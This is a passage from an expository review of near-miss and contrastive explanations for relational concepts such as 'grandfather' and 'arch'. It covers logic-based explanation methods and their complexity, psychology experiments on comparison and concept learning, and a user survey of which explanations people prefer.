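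1. *T* ∪ *q*(Alice) ⊨ interviewed(Alice), and *T* ∪ *q*(Bob) ⊨ interviewed(Bob). Meeting the whole pattern would get either of them an interview.
2. *T* ∪ *F* ⊨ *q*(Alice). Alice does meet the whole pattern.
3. *T* ∪ *F* also entails the commonality filled in for Bob.
4. No smaller part of *q*(Alice) would do, so the pattern contains nothing superfluous.
5. Withdrawing the conflict set from *F* makes the remaining facts consistent with *T* and *q*(Bob), and withdrawing only part of it would not.

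Unlike GeNME, this method leaves the conditions unchanged and lists the ones the foil lacks, so it needs no rewriting filters. It can also report several faults at once. For the block structure with touching pillars, it would include the brick roof that GeNME left out.

### When the foil could not have qualified

Suppose funding no longer makes a person qualified and only leading a group does. Bob would then have to lead a group, which the third rule forbids. Abduction normally allows only additions that are consistent with the knowledge base, so it could not give this answer. Koopmann and colleagues allow the answer and report the conflict with it. Bob would have got an interview if AAAI were a journal and he led the KR group, but he cannot lead a group because he is a postdoc, and the conflict set contains this last fact.

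A conflict can make a counterexample more convincing. In an ontology where nobody is both male and female, the difference between Ian and Jodie contains one condition, being male, and the conflict set contains one fact, that Jodie is female. This fact means that Jodie cannot be a grandfather. If the records did not give her sex, she would still lack the condition of being male, but only because the records were incomplete. Bob's funding could be missing for the same reason.

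### Recorded and implied facts

A *syntactic* explanation may use only recorded facts, while a *semantic* one may also use facts that follow from them. Koopmann and colleagues use the example of a job offer to show why this distinction matters. In their example, professors are qualified, and a qualified nominee gets an offer. The records list Alice as a professor and a nominee, and Bob as qualified.

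The syntactic explanation is that Alice is a professor and a nominee and Bob is neither. This is accurate, but it suggests that Bob needed to be a professor. The semantic explanation uses the implied fact that Alice is qualified. Bob is also qualified, so the only difference is that Alice is a nominee.

However, semantic explanations can also be uninformative. "Alice got an offer and Bob did not" meets all five conditions, because Alice's offer is an implied fact. A program can produce semantic explanations by first using standard reasoning software to add every implied fact to the records, and then looking for syntactic explanations.

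### Three aims that disagree

One question can have many valid explanations. Koopmann and colleagues consider three ways to choose among them: the smallest difference, the fewest conflicts and the largest commonality. In the interview example under its original rules, these aims favour different answers:

| Answer | Difference | Commonality | Conflict | Aims it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funding | AAAI is a journal; Bob has funding | Bob published at AAAI | none | difference, conflicts |
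| group | AAAI is a journal; Bob leads KR | Bob published at AAAI; KR is a group | Bob is a postdoc | difference, commonality |
| trivial | Bob gets an interview | none | none | difference, conflicts |

All three meet the first aim because "smallest" is meant locally here: a difference is smallest if no other explanation's difference is a proper part of it. In the global sense, the smallest difference is the one with the fewest missing facts, which is the trivial answer's, with one. Excluding implied facts rules out the trivial answer and leaves the other two tied.

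The funding answer is surely the most useful to Bob, but aiming for a large commonality selects the group answer. The additional shared condition in the group answer, that KR is a group, has nothing to do with Bob and counts as shared only because the answer hypothetically makes Bob the leader of Alice's own group. Aiming for few conflicts gives the better result here, but it also favours answers in which the foil's failure may be only a gap in the records, so neither aim is a safe default.

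### What each aim costs

Koopmann and colleagues analysed how hard it is to check whether a given syntactic explanation is the best by each aim. The difficulty depends on the logic. EL⊥ is a lightweight logic that can express rules such as "a postdoc cannot lead a group", while ALC also allows full negation.

| Aim | EL⊥ | ALC |
|---|---|---|
| smallest difference, local | polynomial | EXPTIME-complete |
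| smallest difference, by count | coNP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| fewest conflicts | EXPTIME-complete | coNEXPTIME-complete |
| fewest conflicts, no invented individuals | coNP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| largest commonality, by count | coNP-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Problems solvable in polynomial time are usually manageable. Every known method for coNP-complete problems can take exponential time, and every possible method for EXPTIME-complete problems does so in the worst case. The results in the ALC column are less discouraging than they look, because even deciding whether a fact follows from an ALC knowledge base is EXPTIME-complete. Given software that does this well, finding a locally smallest difference takes only a polynomial amount of extra work.

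Avoiding conflicts may require inventing individuals. In one of the paper's abstract examples, restated here in terms of people, anyone who knows someone who knows a member can have a guest pass. Alice is a member and counts as knowing herself. Bob is banned, which means he is not a member and knows no members. To explain what Bob lacks without a conflict, one has to invent a go-between who knows Alice and whom Bob knows. In the worst case, the number of invented individuals grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which makes the explanation too large for any reader to use.

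The local test for the smallest difference takes little computation, but it can accept an answer with more missing facts than necessary. Suppose an answer introduces a new venue for Bob. Three facts are then missing: that he published there, that it is a journal and that he has funding. This answer passes the local test because no other explanation needs only some of these three facts, even though the funding answer in the table needs only two facts.

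### The prototype and its test

Koopmann and colleagues built a program that finds syntactic explanations with a locally smallest difference. It cannot simply fix Alice's justification and then compare Bob with it, because a different justification might give a smaller difference. It therefore starts with a structure that covers many explanations at once and cuts it down:

1. It collects every fact that occurs in some justification for Alice. There are five, and they mention four individuals: Alice, AIJ, KR and the NSF.
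2. It selects individuals for Bob's side, taking those that are as closely linked to Bob as Alice's are to her. This gives Bob and AAAI. It then invents two more to make four.
3. It pairs each individual on Alice's side with each one on Bob's and translates Alice's facts accordingly. Translations that are on record for Bob's side go into the commonality, and the others go into the difference.
4. It removes translations that contradict one another under the rules, then shrinks the difference, the commonality and the conflict set in turn.

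Even in this small example, step 3 turns five facts into 56 translations. Only one of them, that Bob published at AAAI, is already true. Step 2 keeps the answer relevant to Bob. Without it, the program could just as well give the explanation that Bob has not published in AIJ, which leaves out the paper he did publish.

The test used knowledge bases from a 2015 competition for reasoning software, each with at most 10,000 statements. For each one, the researchers generated up to 50 questions. They built a random concept around a random individual and picked a random foil that had something in common with it. In 10 of the usable EL⊥ knowledge bases and 13 of those in ALCI (ALC with inverse relations), every explanation consisted of a single missing fact. They left these out, and the averages for the rest were:

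| | EL⊥ (14 knowledge bases) | ALCI (67 knowledge bases) |
|---|---|---|
| questions answered, out of 50 | 35.1 | 34.7 |
| facts in the commonality | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| facts in the difference | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| facts in the conflict set | 0 | 0.36 |
| invented individuals | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| seconds per explanation | 2.84 | 8.81 |

The explanations are short enough to read. Conflicts were rare, so avoiding them may be feasible in practice despite the worst case. However, the program is slow. Some explanations took more than six minutes, and the averages cover only questions it answered within the ten-minute limit.

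The commonality figures are more disappointing. An average below one half suggests that most explanations contained no shared condition, so readers would rarely have seen the kind of context that makes the joint answer about Alice and Bob clear. Koopmann and colleagues attribute the simple results to simple data. The random foils probably contributed too, since someone with a real question would tend to choose a foil that resembles the reference case.

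### A cheaper method

Three of the same researchers also worked on *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shortcut. The method takes one justification for the reference individual, replaces that individual's name with the foil's and checks which of the resulting facts are missing. On 41 knowledge bases, this took 0.39 seconds on average, and 4% of the explanations involved a conflict. The test cases were selected differently in the two papers, so the times are not directly comparable.

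The shortcut's result depends heavily on which justification it starts from. Starting from Alice's group produces an explanation for Bob that conflicts with his being a postdoc, but starting from her funding does not. The shortcut also changes only Alice's name, so it matches her AIJ paper with an AIJ paper for Bob and leaves out his AAAI paper.

Mahmood and colleagues also question whether the shortest explanation is the best. Suppose there are two ways to qualify for something: meeting two conditions or meeting ten others. Alice meets all twelve. Bob meets none of the ten, and he cannot meet one of the two. A short explanation has four statements: Alice meets the first condition, she meets the second, the two together are enough to qualify, and Bob is not qualified. A longer one has twenty statements, listing each of the ten other conditions as met by Alice and missing for Bob. The longer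 one scores better on their measure, *divergence*, because each condition on one side has a counterpart on the other. That seems sensible for two or three conditions, but twenty statements are a lot to read for the sake of symmetry.

As in the family tree, the explanation depends on the foil. In their example, a company hires Alice, who is qualified and publishes on machine learning. The topic of her publications explains why it hired her rather than Bob, who is also qualified but publishes on mathematics. Her qualification explains why it hired her rather than Carl, who also publishes on machine learning but is not known to be qualified.

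### The difference as a distance

The number of missing facts could also rank foils from near to far. Suppose the interview example had two more applicants, Dana and Eve. Dana has funding and a paper at AAAI, so she lacks only the fact that her venue is a journal. Bob lacks two facts. Eve has neither funding nor publications, so she lacks three if the explanation has to invent a venue for her. Dana is therefore the near miss and Eve the far miss. Unlike degree in GeNME, this measure counts the conditions that a case fails, so it does not depend on whose names are kept.

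Neither paper ranks foils in this way. Both methods take the foil as given, so ranking would require a separate run for every candidate. At 2.84 seconds per run, 1,000 candidates would take about 47 minutes. The prototype also guarantees only a locally smallest difference, so it could give Bob the three-fact answer with an invented venue and rank him level with Eve. A reliable ranking would need the smallest count overall, which is harder to compute.

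The count also depends on what an explanation may use. If Eve's imagined paper can be in AIJ, which is already known to be a journal, she lacks two facts and ties with Bob. In the job-offer example, Bob is two facts away in the syntactic version and one in the semantic version. Even a perfect ranking by distance would not determine which foil suits a particular reader.

### Contrasts in propositional logic

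In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) study similar questions in propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements and has no relations between individuals. In that logic, "published in a journal" would be a single statement, so there would be no venue to compare.

Given two cases, their method returns three formulas. One applies only to the first case, one only to the second, and the third states what they share. Each case's own formula, together with the shared one, explains its classification. The method minimizes the total length and, among equally short answers, prefers the one with the longest shared part. If the question is why one animal is a cat and another a dog, "cannot fly" belongs in the shared part, because it helps separate both from crows.

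Other versions of the problem supply only one case and leave the method to imagine the other. Geibinger and colleagues use a large white bird with webbed feet, no grey wings and a pouch under its beak, which a classifier labels a pelican. The classifier labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. There are two ways to explain why this bird is not a seagull:

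- The *smallest change* is to remove the pouch and make the bird small. It keeps its white body and webbed feet.
- The *shortest explanation* is that the bird has a pouch, while a small bird with no pouch and a grey wing would be a seagull. This takes four terms. Using the white body and webbed feet instead of the grey wing would take five.

The shortest explanation therefore describes a bird that differs in three ways, although a seagull that differs in only two is available. This shows that the shortest explanation does not always describe the nearest counterexample.

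Finding these explanations is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe is harder than NP, but Geibinger and colleagues computed them for small decision trees trained on three standard data sets. According to the formulas, one iris is a versicolor because its petals are between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide, and wider petals would have made it a virginica. In their summary, Geibinger and colleagues write that the change is *longer* petals, but by the formulas, longer petals alone would leave this flower a versicolor. This mismatch suggests that even a small, correct formula can be unclear to specialists.

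None of these three papers tested its explanations with people, although researchers have run user studies on the related task of explaining missing logical conclusions. Mahmood and colleagues call for a study of whether people prefer contrastive explanations to plain justifications, but such a study would not show whether Bob understands the decision any better.

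## Choosing between near and far counterexamples

A program can rank counterexamples by distance, but the top-ranked one is not necessarily the one a person should see. Which one to show depends on how people compare things and on what they already believe about the concept, and psychologists have run experiments on both.

### Why similar things are easier to compare

In *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, Gentner and Markman (1994) predicted that people would find it easier to name differences between a light bulb and a candle than between a light bulb and a cat, even though the bulb and the cat have more differences. In their theory, people compare two things by structural alignment, a process of matching parts and relations that was later used in ALIGN. If two relations match, the things they connect must match too, and each thing can have only one partner.

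This gives two kinds of difference. An *alignable* difference is between two things that play the same role, such as when one arch's pillars stand apart and another's touch. A *nonalignable* difference is something with no counterpart, such as an arch's second pillar when the arch is compared with a tower. Similar things have more matching structure, so they should have more alignable differences.

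To test this, Gentner and Markman gave 32 students a sheet with 40 pairs of words, half of them similar (light bulb and candle) and half dissimilar (light bulb and cat). The students had five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. In a second experiment, each of 48 students saw only similar or only dissimilar pairs, so nobody could skip the dissimilar ones in favour of more eye-catching pairs. The average numbers of differences were:

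| | Similar pairs | Dissimilar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, all differences | 11.44 | 5.88 |
| – alignable | 8.97 | 3.88 |
| – nonalignable | 2.47 | 2.00 |
| Experiment 2, all differences | 18.42 | 13.79 |
| – alignable | 15.63 | 11.54 |
| – nonalignable | 2.79 | 2.25 |

Nearly all of the advantage came from alignable differences. The small gaps in nonalignable differences were not significant.

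Rabold and colleagues cite this study in support of near misses, but they mistakenly write that people find differences more easily between *dissimilar* items. The word should be "similar", which fits their example that a candle is better than a cat for explaining what a light bulb is. That example goes a little beyond the experiment, in which students listed differences and did not explain or learn any concept.

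The study supports only part of the case for near misses. Similar pairs produced a wider variety of differences, including parts, size, power source and temperature. So although a candle is easy to compare with a light bulb, the comparison doesn't isolate one reason why a candle isn't a light bulb. A good near miss has to be both easy to align and different in very few ways.

### Similar scenes on opposite sides of the boundary

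A more direct test used physical Bongard problems, which are puzzles made of drawings of objects in simple physical scenes. The scenes on the left share one concept and those on the right share another, and the solver isn't told which features matter. In one problem, the objects on the left are unstable and those on the right are stable.

In *Similarity-based Ordering of Instances for Efficient Concept Learning*, Weitnauer, Carvalho and colleagues (2014) gave people 22 of these problems, showing two scenes at a time from either the same side or opposite sides. They also separately varied how similar neighbouring scenes were within a side and across sides. People could go through the pairs as often as they liked before classifying new scenes and writing down the rule.

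People wrote significantly more correct rules when each pair contained similar scenes from opposite sides, essentially a member of the concept and a near miss. Whether scenes from the same side were similar made no significant difference.

A second experiment showed all 16 scenes at once and varied which ones were next to each other. This time the results were reversed. People did better when neighbouring scenes on the same side were dissimilar, and similarity across the two sides had no significant effect. In *Perception and Simulation During Concept Learning*, Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter (2023) later combined one finding from each experiment into a single rule, that similar neighbours help across categories and hinder within one.

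The researchers propose that people who see two scenes look for differences, while people who see two whole groups look for what each group has in common. They formed this hypothesis after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, the first experiment is the better guide for explanations that show one member beside one counterexample.

The choice of pairs mattered even when people saw all the scenes at once. Those who saw them in the least helpful arrangement did significantly worse than people who saw well-chosen pairs.

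### Distance between members of the concept

"Near" and "far" can also describe two cases that both belong to the concept. In *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (2021), a formal study of teaching, a teacher may show either a similar case with the opposite label or a dissimilar case with the same label. The similar case shows where the concept stops, and the dissimilar case shows how much can vary within it.

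*Children's generalization of novel names in comparison settings* (Thibaut and Witt, 2023) studied the second kind with 214 children aged three and four. An experimenter taught them made-up words for relations, such as "buxi" for "cutter" in "this knife is the buxi for the watermelon". Some children saw only one pair of objects. Others saw a second pair that was close to the first (another knife and an orange) or far from it (a cleaver and some meat).

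The children then had to find the buxi for something new. In near tests this was a sheet of paper, with scissors as the right answer, and in distant tests it was a beard, with a shaver as the right answer. Each child had seven tests of each kind. The table counts the children who chose the right relation at least five times out of seven:

| What the child saw | Near tests | Distant tests |
|---|---|---|
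| one pair | 3 of 63 | 7 of 63 |
| two close pairs | 29 of 76 | 29 of 76 |
| two far pairs | 28 of 75 | 15 of 75 |

A second pair clearly helped. On the distant tests, only close pairs gave significantly better results than a single pair, although the difference between close and far pairs was not significant. The three-year-olds seem to have had the most trouble with far pairs. After far pairs, 2 of 36 passed the distant tests, compared with 10 of 38 after close pairs.

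However, the evidence for close pairs is mixed. An earlier study by Thibaut and Witt found far pairs better for relational words, and far examples were also better for words that name objects, such as foods. These results may be consistent with the Bongard problems if varied members help only when the learner can see what they have in common. Adults who can solve physical puzzles may see this when a three-year-old cannot.

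This experiment helps in choosing a second category member to show, but not in choosing between near and far misses, because no child in it saw a counterexample. There is some reason to show a second member, because explanations normally give the labels, and *Learning mode and comparison in relational category learning* reports that pairs from the same category led to very accurate classification when learners saw the labels, but not when they had to guess them.

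### Noticing the relation but missing the roles

A person can learn to tell a member from a near miss without learning the concept. *Learning relational concepts from within- versus between-category comparisons* (Corral, Kurtz and Jones, 2018) proposes that people sometimes treat a relation as another feature, which saves them the effort of aligning the cases. If a ball is inside a box in one picture and outside it in the next, the list "ball, box, inside" is enough to tell the pictures apart. But the list doesn't record which thing is inside which, so it fails when the learner has to distinguish a square in a triangle from a triangle in a square.

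The same could happen with grandfathers. A reader could learn "male, with two parent links to the other person" from Ian and Jodie, and then accept Mat as Ian's grandfather. GeNME reverses both parent links to get the counterexample of Mat and Ian, which prevents this mistake because it has the right kind of links in the wrong direction.

Layout can make the necessary comparisons easier. *Enhancing Visuospatial Mapping in Relational Category Learning* (Lee, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) used the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, 23 problems in which people sort images of irregular shapes into two categories. The concepts include "two shapes touch" and "the small shape is inside the large one". Most of the counterexamples are near misses, with similar shapes in the wrong arrangement.

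The 64 students could always see the images they had already classified, with coloured borders that marked the right category. The display grouped these images by category for half of the students and kept them in order of appearance for the others. Students with grouped images failed to learn 9.9% of the problems, compared with 22% for the others, and needed an average of 8.2 attempts before a run of seven correct answers, compared with 11.7. A second experiment with 136 students confirmed the advantage of grouping. Both groups had the same kinds of counterexample and the same labels, so the advantage came from easier comparison rather than nearer counterexamples.

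Lee and colleagues also coloured the objects to show which ones played the same role in different images. The colours helped learning when they made the matches clear and added information that the shapes did not already show, but interfered with it otherwise. For example, when the concept was "two identical shapes", the identical shapes were given different colours, which drew attention to an irrelevant difference. Colour might therefore help readers match the grandparent, parent and grandchild in two parts of a family tree, but it would add little to an arch, where position already shows which block is the roof.

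### The case for far misses

One argument for far misses is that they show the broad domain of a concept. Someone who has no idea what kind of thing an arch is may learn more from seeing a tower, or even a tree, than from a subtle change to the pillars. Gentner and Markman's results give some support to the idea that distant contrasts bring out general differences. In their first experiment, 65% of the differences that students listed for dissimilar pairs concerned the items' function or category.

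Another argument is that a near miss can mislead readers who do not yet see the structure. Readers who look only at the objects see no difference between an arch and the same blocks with the pillars touching, so the different labels seem arbitrary.

Some adults tend to look at objects first. In *Relational reasoning as a learned bias*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 62 students a card with two identical shapes and asked which of two other cards matched it. One had a different pair of identical shapes, and the other had one of the original shapes beside a new shape. Both answers were acceptable, but 39% of the students almost always chose the repeated shape, and 48% almost always chose the matching relation. The two groups did about equally well on a test of general reasoning.

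The worry is reasonable, but a far miss may not be the remedy. In the Bongard experiment with pairs, contrasts between dissimilar scenes gave worse results than contrasts between similar ones. However, the experiment may have left out the people who could not see the structure, because the researchers excluded 90 of the 188 participants for not finishing or for solving no problems. Among the children who learned relational words, the youngest had more trouble when the examples were far apart, which hints that near examples may also help people who struggle to see the structure.

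Telling readers which relation to look at may work better than giving them a more distant case. Yang and colleagues had 23 of the students who preferred repeated shapes watch an experimenter choose by relation, and asked them to explain the choices. The 11 who mostly gave relational explanations went on to choose by relation 84% of the time when the shapes were identical. Because these 11 were not randomly selected, their explanations may be partly a sign of the change rather than its cause.

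Far misses are also doubtful on logical grounds because, like long explanations, they contain more differences and so leave more possible reasons open. Suppose a reader has seen one arch and is considering four conditions, each of which may or may not be required. There are 16 possible rules. A counterexample that fails one condition rules out 8 of them, while one that fails all four rules out only the rule that requires nothing. A far miss that fails the same condition as a near miss, and others besides, rules out nothing that the near miss doesn't. This assumes that the reader is already thinking about the right conditions. A far miss is most useful to somebody who is not, but a sentence such as "an arch is a way of arranging blocks" may help them just as much.

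### Ruling out a likely mistake

A counterexample is useful to a reader only if the reader would otherwise have got it wrong. This suggests a different principle from distance, which is to show the case that rules out the reader's most likely mistakes. Let *H* be the set of rules the reader might have in mind and *p*(*h*) the probability of each rule *h*. The value of showing case *x* is then

value(*x*) = Σ *p*(*h*), summed over the rules *h* in *H* that give *x* the wrong label

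This formula also applies to members of the concept, which matters because counterexamples can correct only rules that are too broad. Someone who thinks a grandfather has to be a *father's* father will already agree that none of the counterexamples in the family tree is a grandfather. To learn that their rule is too narrow, they need to see a grandfather on the mother's side.

Estimating the probabilities is the difficult part. A designer could collect common mistakes or ask the reader to classify a few cases first. At least one decision-support system predicts the user's answer and uses it as the foil. The interface in *Relational Concept Learning via Guided Interactive Discovery* lets learners change an example themselves and see whether it still fits the concept, so they can test whatever they are unsure about.

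### When the nearest counterexample teaches most

Theoretical results show that the value of a near contrast can depend greatly on the concept. In *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025), a learner asks about a case and receives its label and the nearest case with the opposite label. The table gives the worst-case number of questions needed to identify a concept. In the first two rows, the middle column instead gives the number needed to get within a small error ε, omitting constants.

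| Concept | Labels only | With the nearest opposite case |
|---|---|---|
| a cut-off on a scale | log(1/ε) | 1 |
| a box in *k* dimensions | *k* log(1/ε) | 2 |
| certain features, out of *m*, must all be present | *m* | 1 |
| the same, plus a feature that reverses the answer | *m* | *m* |
| an odd number of certain features must be present | *m* | *m* − 1 or *m* |

If the cut-off is a pass mark, a learner who asks whether a score of 30 passes is told that it fails and is also given the lowest passing score, which is the pass mark itself.

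In the third row, the most informative pair can be a very distant failure and the success nearest to it. Suppose a scheme has ten possible requirements, and a learner asks about an applicant who meets none of them. The nearest successful applicant meets only the necessary ones, so comparing the two reveals the whole rule. If the learner instead asks about a successful applicant, the nearest failure lacks just one necessary requirement and reveals only that one.

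Nearness doesn't help in the fourth row. If a form has a final box that reverses the decision when ticked, the nearest opposite case can always be the same form with that box changed, so the learner learns nothing about the other questions. In the last row, the teacher can keep changing the same relevant feature. An explainer has a similar problem when it shows several near misses that all break the same condition, as GeNME does when it returns four grandmother pairs.

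These results assume that learners know the teacher chooses the nearest counterexample, which lets them reject any rule under which another case would have been nearer. A reader of an explanation can make this inference only if told that the counterexample is the nearest one available. Even then, the inference is weaker when the system searches a small set of records, because the nearest possible case may not be among them.

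Mansouri and colleagues also study a distance that changes as the learner eliminates rules. It is the share of the remaining rules that give two cases different labels. The nearest opposite case is therefore the one that the largest number of remaining rules wrongly put in the same class as the original, so showing it eliminates as many rules as possible. This is the principle of targeting likely mistakes, with every remaining rule treated as equally likely.

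For concepts with *s* alternative sets of required features, the changing distance requires at most *s* questions, however many features there are, while the ordinary count of differing features requires a number of questions that grows with the total number of features.

### Counterexamples built to defeat shortcuts

Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, applies a similar idea to a test for language models. Each problem contains several small "worlds" of objects with properties and relations, and labels that mark some of the objects as members of an unknown concept. The model has to write one logical rule for the concept. In the contrastive version, the rule must reproduce the labels in every positive world and must not reproduce them exactly in any negative world. The problems are built in this way:

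1. The generator collects plausible wrong rules. Some are simple shortcuts, and others are small changes to the right rule, such as a missing condition or two swapped arguments.
2. It creates positive worlds until only two to four of the wrong rules still fit all of them.
3. It creates each negative world so that at least one of these surviving rules fits its labels exactly and the right rule does not.

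A negative world is a counterexample aimed at a specific mistake. GPT-5.2, the best model Batzoglou tested, solved 82.5% of the 200 problems and failed on a negative world in only 0.5%.

Even so, most of the successful answers were not the intended concept. Batzoglou checked them on new positive worlds. Among answers about as short as the intended rule, between 7% and 17% reproduced all the labels in a new world, depending on the model. In a version of the test without negative worlds, 77% to 98% did. This gap came from the positive worlds, not from the addition of negative ones. The generator had deliberately chosen positive worlds that some wrong rules still fit, so they narrowed down the concept less, and two negative worlds could not make up for it.

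People may behave differently from language models, but the warning also applies to explanations. A counterexample chosen to correct one mistake does not correct others, and it cannot replace well-chosen examples of the concept.

### Choosing cases for "grandfather"

Suppose a reader is learning the word "grandfather" from the family tree and has seen only that Ian is Kate's grandfather. Imagine that ten such readers have formed these mistaken rules (the numbers are invented):

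- Four think it means any grandparent.
- Two think it means any male ancestor.
- Two think it means only a father's father.
- One thinks it means any male two generations away, older or younger.
- One thinks it means anybody in the same family tree.

The table shows how many readers each further case would correct, first on its own and then after everyone has seen Jodie and Kate:

| Case | Grandfather? | Readers corrected | After Jodie and Kate |
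|---|---|---|---|
| Jodie, Kate | no | 5 | – |
| Ian, Tom | no | 3 | 2 |
| Alan, Kate | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Mat, Ian | no | 2 | 1 |
| Becky, Alison | no | 1 | 0 |

The first counterexample should be the near miss, Jodie and Kate, which GeNME also chooses. The explanation should place them beside Ian and Kate, label both pairs, and include a sentence saying that Jodie is not male. The far miss is Becky and Alison, two women with no line of descent between them. This pair rules out only the vaguest idea of the concept, which the near miss has already ruled out.

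Two pairs tie for the next place. Alan and Kate are a good choice because Kate stays the same but the link runs through her mother, so the reader sees a second grandfather who differs from Ian in a way that doesn't matter. Ian and Tom can follow, to show that a father is one generation too close. GeNME would not find Ian and Tom with the two filters it used, because this pair breaks the chain of parents without reversing it.

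That makes four cases, including the original. No experiment described here establishes the best number for adults, but more cases don't always help. Thibaut and Witt cite earlier work in which six-year-olds learned more from four examples than from two, but four-year-olds did not.

The last case, Mat and Ian, works better as a question to the reader. If the reader says that Mat is not Ian's grandfather, the explanation can stop there. If the reader says he is, the system has identified the mistake without having to guess. It can then show Mat and Ian beside the reversed pair, Ian and Mat, with the direction of the parent links marked.

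## Which explanations people say they prefer

The tests described so far show which near misses GeNME finds, but not whether people want them as explanations. Rabold and colleagues therefore ran an online survey that compared near misses with farther ones and with two more ordinary kinds of explanation, a general rule and an example.

The survey had 73 participants aged 18 to 64, who each judged explanations of both "grandfather" and "arch". The researchers excluded another 78 people for finishing in ten minutes or less or for failing attention checks.

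For "grandfather", participants saw the family tree and imagined talking to a friend, Kate, who comes from a Native American tribe with different definitions of family relations. Kate wants to understand how Ian is her grandfather. The four explanations were:

- Rule: "A grandfather is a male parent of one of your parents."
- Example: "One of your parents, Tom, has a male parent called Ian", which makes Ian Kate's grandfather.
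- Near miss: "Jodie, the female parent of your parent Tom is NOT your grandfather", but your grandmother.
- Far miss: Mat is not Ian's grandfather but his grandson, being "the male child of Tom, who is the child of Ian".

For "arch", participants imagined playing with building blocks with their five-year-old son. They saw all six structures from the GeNME run, with the focus on `struct1`. The rule was a sentence (two rectangular blocks, which do not touch, support a triangular one). The other explanations were pictures of `struct1` itself as the example, `struct4` as the near miss (a wedge on two touching bricks) and `struct6` as the far miss (a brick on two touching bricks).

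Neither far miss in the survey is very far. Mat and Ian are linked through Tom, as Ian and Kate are, but in the wrong direction, and `struct6` differs from `struct4` only in its roof. The survey therefore compared near misses with slightly less near ones and included nothing as distant as a tower.

### Choices between single explanations

Four types make six pairs, and participants chose the more helpful explanation from each pair. That gives 438 choices per concept. Rabold and colleagues report the share of all these choices that went to each type. A type appears in only three of the six pairs, so its share cannot exceed 0.50, and doubling the share gives the percentage of its own comparisons that it won:

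| Explanation | Grandfather, share | Grandfather, won | Arch, share | Arch, won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule | 0.43 | 86% | 0.30 | 60% |
| example | 0.37 | 74% | 0.45 | 90% |
| near miss | 0.17 | 34% | 0.18 | 36% |
| far miss | 0.03 | 6% | 0.08 | 16% |

The near miss won about a third of its comparisons, but most of those wins came against the far miss. When participants chose between the two, 65 of 73 preferred the near miss for "grandfather" and 58 of 73 preferred it for "arch". Both results are highly significant. The near miss's share of 0.17 for "grandfather" is about 74 wins. Subtracting the 65 wins against the far miss leaves roughly ten in 146 comparisons with the rule or the example, or about 6%. For "arch", the same calculation leaves about 21 wins, or 14%.

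For "arch", the far miss won about 20 times in 146 against the rule and the example (a picture of an arch), about as often as the near miss. So participants cared about nearness when they compared two counterexamples directly, but they were hardly more likely to choose a near counterexample than a far one over the rule or the example.

Whether participants preferred a rule or an example depended on the concept. For "grandfather", 51 participants chose the rule, while for "arch", 58 chose the example. Of the 40 people who switched between types, 38 preferred the rule for "grandfather" and the example for "arch". Rabold and colleagues had expected this because "grandfather" is an abstract concept and "arch" is a visual one. But the arch example was also a picture, while the rule was a sentence, and the example was meant for a five-year-old, so it is unclear from the survey which of these factors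 explains the difference.

### Choices between combinations

Participants then chose between combinations of two types. There are six combinations and 15 ways to set one against another. Each combination appears in five of the 15, so its share cannot exceed one third, and multiplying by three gives the percentage of comparisons it won:

| Combination | Grandfather, share | Grandfather, won | Arch, share | Arch, won |
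|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule + example | 0.32 | 96% | 0.25 | 75% |
| rule + near miss | 0.21 | 63% | 0.14 | 42% |
| example + near miss | 0.19 | 57% | 0.27 | 81% |
| example + far miss | 0.13 | 39% | 0.21 | 63% |
| rule + far miss | 0.13 | 39% | 0.08 | 24% |
| near miss + far miss | 0.02 | 6% | 0.04 | 12% |

Rabold and colleagues had suggested that a rule with a near miss might be the most efficient way to explain a relational concept. Participants ranked this combination second for "grandfather" and fourth for "arch". For "arch", they preferred an example with a far miss to a rule with a near miss, so having a picture of an arch mattered more to them than how close the counterexample was.

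Near misses did best for "arch", where an example with a near miss came first at 81%, slightly ahead of a rule with an example at 75%. The significance tests in the published paper compare near misses with far ones and rules with examples, and do not show whether this lead is more than chance.

Explanations that gave two counterexamples but no rule or member of the concept came last both times. This is hardly surprising, because knowing that neither Jodie nor Mat is a grandfather does not tell Kate what a grandfather is.

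### Ratings by purpose

Finally, participants rated each type from 1 ("not at all" helpful) to 5 ("absolutely") for three purposes: understanding the general concept, understanding why a particular case belongs to it, and understanding what it excludes. The averages were:

| Concept and purpose | Rule | Example | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grandfather, general concept | 4.97 | 4.52 | 2.93 | 2.19 |
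| grandfather, particular case | 4.14 | 4.70 | 2.49 | 2.37 |
| grandfather, what it excludes | 2.95 | 2.62 | 4.30 | 3.67 |
| arch, general concept | 4.45 | 4.70 | 2.70 | 2.36 |
| arch, particular case | 4.56 | 4.27 | 2.74 | 2.38 |
| arch, what it excludes | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.95 | 3.82 |

Near misses lead only for showing what the concept excludes. For the other two purposes, their averages are below the middle of the scale.

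Part of that lead comes from the question, which asked what helps to show what does *not* belong to a concept. People will naturally answer with a case that does not belong, and far misses also beat rules and examples here. Comparing near misses with far misses is more informative. The difference is 0.63 for "grandfather", which is highly significant, but only 0.13 for "arch" (p = 0.29), which could easily be chance.

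For arches, participants found the rule better for understanding why a particular structure is an arch, and the example better for understanding arches in general. Rabold and colleagues note that this is surprising but do not explain it. A likely reason is that the example was `struct1`, the structure being explained, and pointing at it again gives no reason why it is an arch. The "grandfather" example did give a reason, because it spelled out the link through Tom. It was the rule with names filled in, so "example" refers to two rather different kinds of explanation in this survey.

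### What the survey leaves open

The survey's main weakness is that each concept had only one near miss and one far miss. With 73 participants, we can be fairly confident that most people would choose the sentence about Jodie over the one about Mat. That doesn't show that they would choose near misses over far misses in general. More participants would not help, because the survey needed more concepts and counterexamples.

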